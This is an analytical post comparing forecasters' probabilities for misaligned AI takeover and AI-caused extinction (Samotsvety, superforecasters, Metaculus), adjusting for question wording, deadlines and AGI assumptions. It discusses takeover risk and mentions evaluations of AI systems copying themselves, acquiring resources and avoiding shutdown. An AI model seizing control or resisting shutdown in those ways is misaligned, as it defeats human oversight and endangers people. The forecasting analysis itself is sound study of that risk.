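Samotsvety's 25% for a misaligned AI takeover and the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction differ by a factor of 87 in odds. Using the two groups' answers to more similar questions reduces the factor to between 10 and 20. Reducing it further requires a superforecaster estimate for an outcome broader than extinction. The best evidence on that comes from a different set of superforecasters, whose answer leaves a factor of 5 to 10. Metaculus users and superforecasters differ by a factor of only about 4.5 before matching, and most of that comes from the three years between their forecasts.

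### The whole calculation

In the table, "measured" means forecasters gave both numbers in answer to a question, and "assumed" means at least one number is a forecast multiplied by a guess.

| Step | Samotsvety or Metaculus | Superforecasters | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, as published | 25% | 0.38% | 87 | Measured |
| Both assume AGI by 2070 | 38% | 1% | 61 | Measured |
| Superforecasters' deadline moves from 2100 to 2200 | 38% | 3% | 20 | Measured |
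| Only Samotsvety's five less-engaged members | 23% | 3% | 10 | Measured |
| Extinction widened by a factor of 2 | 38% (the five: 23%) | 6% | 10 (the five: 5) | Assumed |
| Extinction widened by a factor of 5.6 | 38% (the five: 23%) | 17% | 3 (the five: 1.5) | Assumed |
| Metaculus, AI catastrophe, October 2025 | 8.9% | 2.13% | 4.5 | Measured, three years apart |
| Metaculus, population below 5,000, October 2025 | 2% | 0.38% | 5 | Measured, three years apart |
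| Metaculus, AI catastrophe, June 2022 | 3.06% | 2.13% | 1.5 | Measured |
| Metaculus, population below 5,000, scaled back to June 2022 | 0.7% | 0.38% | 1.8 | Assumed |

Assuming AGI by 2070 closes only part of the gap because it raises both forecasts, multiplying the superforecasters' odds by 2.6 and Samotsvety's by 1.8. Samotsvety's outcome also changes from a takeover to any existential catastrophe caused by AI, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assuming AGI.

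Samotsvety's question has no end date, and moving the superforecasters' deadline to 2200 to allow for this narrows the gap more than any other measured adjustment.

The survey's superforecasters never gave a figure for existential catastrophe, so the last two Samotsvety rows multiply their 3% for extinction by a guessed factor of 5.6, the tournament's ratio of AI catastrophe risk to AI extinction risk. A factor of 1 would leave the gaps at 20 and 10. A reader of the tournament's AI results also guessed that a forecast of existential risk would have fallen between the extinction and catastrophe forecasts.

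### Problems with the factor of 5.6

The 5.6 multiplier comes from forecasts that aren't conditional on AGI. Some of the superforecasters' 2.13% must cover wars and accidents involving fairly limited systems, which would rarely kill everyone. If AGI exists, a larger share of catastrophes should end in extinction, so the multiplier should be smaller. Extinction's share of catastrophe risk in the superforecasters' forecasts rises from 1% for 2030 to 18% for 2100, which is consistent with this. If the share reached 25%, as the tournament's AI experts implied for 2100, the multiplier would be 4 and the gap would be 4.5 instead of 3.

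The factor also includes mass death unrelated to takeover, such as an accidental nuclear war that leaves the survivors in charge. Excluding these cases would lower the factor.

The 2.13% estimate would be higher if it included takeovers that kill less than a tenth of humanity, which the tournament's catastrophe question doesn't count. Based on Redwood Research's estimate of deaths from a takeover, up to 56% of takeovers could fall below that threshold. Including them could slightly more than double the part of the 2.13% that comes from takeovers.

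These errors have opposite effects, and no forecast shows which is larger. The best check is Good Judgment's direct question about losing control of AGI, on which its superforecasters' median was 6%. That is about a third of the 17% that the factor of 5.6 produces, and exactly what the factor of 2 produces. The row for the factor of 2 is therefore better supported than the word "assumed" suggests, although the 3% and 6% estimates came from different groups of people.

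### Changing the order of the steps

How much of the gap each step in the table explains depends on which steps came before it.

In the tournament, the superforecasters who answered the follow-up survey had given a 0.225% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100. Their estimate rose to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070, and to 3% when the deadline was also extended. Assuming AGI multiplied the odds by 4.5, and extending the deadline multiplied them by a further 3.1.

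Extending the deadline first requires a number that nobody gave, the chance of extinction by 2200 if AGI has not arrived by 2070. Suppose it is 1.5%, half of the figure for an earlier AGI. The superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 13%, so their unconditional forecast for 2200 would be:

$$0.13 \times 3\% + 0.87 \times 1.5\% \approx 1.7\%$$

Extending the deadline first raises the estimate by a factor of 7.6 (0.225% to 1.7%), and adding the condition then raises it by a factor of only 1.8 (1.7% to 3%). Both orders start and end at the same numbers. Extending the deadline has a larger effect when done first because the estimate then also covers futures where AGI arrives after 2070, which these superforecasters thought more likely than not.

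How much assuming AGI narrows the gap with Samotsvety also depends on the baseline. Starting from the full tournament's estimate of 0.38%, the gap falls from 87-fold to 61-fold, a factor of 1.4. Starting from the 0.225% estimate of the people who answered both surveys, it falls from 148-fold to 61-fold, a factor of 2.4. The smaller group is the fairer baseline, so the table probably understates the effect of assuming AGI.

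The order of adjustments matters even more when the disagreement is measured in percentage points. Widening the outcome multiplies the estimate by 5.6, which adds 1.75 points if this adjustment comes first (0.38% to 2.13%) and nearly 14 points if it comes last (3% to 17%). Any claim that a particular mismatch explains, say, a third of the disagreement therefore depends on the order and unit chosen, and a different choice could give a very different share.

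### Which choices move the result most

The comparison of 38% with 3% is the last in the table that includes all of Samotsvety's members and needs no multiplier. Each row of the next table except the last changes one thing about this comparison.

| Change | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% and 3% | 20 |
| Keep the superforecasters' deadline at 2100 | 38% and 1% | 61 |
| Take half a point off for causes other than AI | 38% and 2.5% | 24 |
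| Restore Samotsvety's highest and lowest answers | 42% and 3% | 23 |
| Count only takeover for Samotsvety | 31% and 3% | 14 |
| Use Good Judgment's superforecasters and broader outcome | 38% and 6% | 10 |
| Use Samotsvety's five less-engaged members | 23% and 3% | 10 |
| Both of the last two changes | 23% and 6% | 5 |

The 31% is Eli Lifland's conversion of the 25% estimate for takeover. The half point is a rough allowance for the nuclear wars, pandemics and other disasters that the survey question didn't exclude.

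Ranked by how far each one could move the gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters, the mismatches are:

1. The outcome. Good Judgment's question suggests a factor of about 2, but anything from 1 to 6.5 fits some of the evidence.
2. The deadline, with a factor of 3.
3. The choice of Samotsvety members, with a factor of 2 on both questions about risk.
4. The assumption of AGI by 2070, with a factor of 1.4 to 2.4.
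5. Samotsvety's assumption that no other catastrophe comes first, with a factor of 1.1 to 1.3.
6. The date of the forecasts, which hardly matters, because they were only weeks apart.

The assumption of AGI matters less now than it did in 2022. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AGI so much sooner that assuming it by 2070 would multiply their extinction odds by only about 1.6, if they still thought AGI as dangerous as before. The date of the forecasts would matter more if either group's risk estimates had changed, but Samotsvety seems to have stood by its own. When it published forecasts of other disasters in October 2024, it still referred readers to its 2022 figures for AI.

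The ranking excludes the choice of averaging method because it makes the gap uncertain without correcting anything. Using medians for both groups again gives a gap of 87, while geometric means give about 200 and plain means could give as little as 12. The 2023 debate between sceptics and worried experts shows a similar but smaller effect. Rosenberg and colleagues report that, at the end of the debate, the median estimates of existential catastrophe were 0.12% and 20%, a gap of 208, and the means were 0.46% and 23.8%, a gap of 68. One or two relatively worried sceptics are enough to raise their group's mean to almost four times its median.

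### Comparison with the direct tests

The smallest gaps in the table, 3 and 1.5, have no support from any question that superforecasters answered directly.

Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's argument asked the question closest to Samotsvety's on AI takeover, and the two groups' estimates for takeover by 2070 still differ by a factor of 8 to 41. Samotsvety's five less-engaged members gave 14%, which scales to about 9% by 2070 on their own AGI timeline and reduces the difference to a factor of 4 to 19.

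Samotsvety's 25% is about 9 times the sceptics' estimate in the 2023 debate for all the bad outcomes except extinction and misery caused by deliberate misuse. It is about 70 times their estimate for existential catastrophe, even after allowing for the takeovers that Ryan Greenblatt thought the definition missed.

Some of these tests probably overstate the disagreement. The debate's organisers chose some participants for their scepticism, and multiplying probabilities across Carlsmith's six steps may push the final estimate down. Good Judgment's direct question about AGI has neither problem, and it gives a gap of 10 for the whole of Samotsvety and 5 for the five. However, the superforecasters gave their final answers eight months after Samotsvety did, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between. If those releases raised the superforecasters' estimate to 6%, the gap in September 2022 was larger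 than 10.

### Metaculus and the superforecasters

The two Metaculus comparisons from October 2025 are similar, at 4.5 for catastrophe and a little over 5 for a population below 5,000. They come from separate questions with different forecasters, so the agreement is mildly reassuring.

The gap for catastrophe is much smaller when the estimates are from the same date. Using Metaculus's June 2022 estimate of 3.06%, the gap is 1.5. Using the community prediction, it is probably 1.9 to 3.

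There is no such comparison for extinction, because lbiii opened the question about a population below 5,000 only in August 2024. In October 2025, that question's forecast was 2%, about 22% of Metaculus's catastrophe figure. Applying the same share to the June 2022 catastrophe figure of 3.06% gives an extinction estimate of roughly 0.7% for that month and a gap of 1.8.

The superforecasters' estimate can also be adjusted forward to 2025, instead of adjusting Metaculus's back to 2022. If their odds of an AI catastrophe had doubled after ChatGPT, as Metaculus's did, their estimate would be about 4.3%, and the odds implied by Metaculus's 8.9% would be 2.2 times theirs. If their forecast had risen 2.9-fold, as their shorter AGI timelines alone would imply, it would be 6.2%, and the ratio would be 1.5. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI catastrophe again in 2026, and the superforecasters'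 medians from that survey could replace these guesses if the Institute published them.

The remaining gap is a factor of 1.5 to 3 in all of these estimates. Metaculus's own figure doubled in 15 months, so a gap of this size is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in a forecast.

Metaculus users are also much closer to the superforecasters than to Samotsvety on the danger of AGI itself. In October 2025, they gave a 2% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Superforecasters in the follow-up survey had given a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. In terms of odds, the Metaculus estimate is about twice the superforecasters' estimate, and Samotsvety's 38% is about 30 times the Metaculus estimate. However, the Metaculus question has a short deadline and counts only extinction.

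### The case that the disagreement is mostly about wording

An 87-fold gap in the odds is between six and seven doublings, and a 10-fold gap is a little over three. Comparing different published answers therefore removes about half of the doublings, even though no forecaster changed their mind. Using the five less-engaged members' estimates together with Good Judgment's broader question leaves just over two doublings.

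The gap between Good Judgment's 6% and the five Samotsvety members' 23%, about two doublings, could easily be chance. Individual answers to Samotsvety's question about AGI ranged from 4% to 98%. If we treat the members as a random sample and estimate the spread from that range, an interval of two standard errors either side of the five's 23% runs from about 4% to 69%, which includes 6%. For all eleven members the interval runs from about 14% to 70%, which excludes 6%, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole group's gap.

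Among tournament participants who answered the follow-up survey, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2% and superforecasters put it at 0.225%, a ninefold gap. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the gap was 6.3-fold for extinction by 2100 (6% and 1%) and 2.4-fold for extinction by 2200 (7% and 3%). On these numbers, most of the apparent disagreement about whether AI would kill everyone was about when it would happen. The answers were rough, with no reward for accuracy, but the same people answered all three questions.

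Superforecasters also give higher probabilities when a question covers smaller disasters or longer periods. They gave 70% for a much smaller AI disaster by 2050, and the sceptics in the 2023 debate, most of them superforecasters, gave 30% for a very bad outcome within a thousand years.

The two sides' priorities are closer than their probabilities. Hadshar reports that the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, and how they would divide the time of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share each time, before and after the tournament. The only exception was a question about dividing $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing so far, where superforecasters surveyed after the tournament put nuclear weapons first and AI second. In the 2023 debate, one sceptic wrote that a 1% chance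 and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response. This doesn't show that the two groups agree about the probability, but it does suggest that the superforecasters thought AI risk deserved attention despite their 0.38% estimate.

### The case that the disagreement is mostly about danger

Some of the steps in the table remove real disagreement along with differences in wording. Samotsvety's question about AGI had no end date, but its members may well have expected a catastrophe to follow AGI within a few years or decades. If so, the superforecasters' forecast for 2200 includes a century of slow-moving risk that Samotsvety wasn't worried about, and extending the deadline hides a disagreement about how soon after AGI a catastrophe would come. Using five Samotsvety members instead of eleven selects those whose estimates happen to be closer to the superforecasters',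 without making the questions more alike.

Without those two steps, but still assuming AGI and a factor of 2 for the outcome, the estimates are 38% and 2%, a 30-fold gap in odds. Wording then accounts for about a quarter of the original gap, measured in doublings. If the longer deadline also counts as wording, the gap falls to 10-fold and wording accounts for about half. In both cases the estimates are conditional on AGI existing, so longer timelines can't explain the remaining gap.

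The same pattern is stronger in the 2023 debate. Both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100. If the whole risk comes from such AI, the chance of existential catastrophe once it exists is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the other side, slightly further apart than before this adjustment. The two sides' estimates still did not overlap at the end, when the most worried sceptic was at 2% and the least worried expert on the other side was at 2.4%, though the organisers had chosen participants whose views were far apart.

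The two groups agreed about powerful AI but disagreed about how much it would do. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The sceptics' median was 2% and the worried group's was 43%, and every sceptic gave a lower estimate than anyone in the worried group. A superforecaster who took part in the original tournament guessed that about half of the dispute in that tournament was over how powerful AI would be this century. Assuming AGI in a survey question may not remove that half, because a sceptic can imagine AGI arriving and the world changing little.

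The two sides also react to different evidence. If researchers found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030 that most careful people accepted, the median worried participant would cut their forecast from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions that might bring the sides together by 2030. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair. Better questions should have removed more of the disagreement if it were about wording.

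A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the two sides start from different assumptions. The worried group began its account of its position by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, a point the sceptics left out when they summarised the other side. One sceptic instead saw many uncertain steps between the present and extinction. This difference can produce a large gap between estimates. Suppose there are five independent steps, each a coin flip. The chance of extinction is 97% if humanity survives only when all five go well, but 3% if extinction requires all five to go badly.

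The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and the worried group tended to reason from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Months of argument moved neither side much, in the debate or in the tournament that Karger and colleagues describe. These different starting points explain the roughly tenfold gap that remains between Samotsvety and the superforecasters on their most closely matched questions better than differences in how the questions define extinction. Metaculus and the superforecasters differ little once the dates match.
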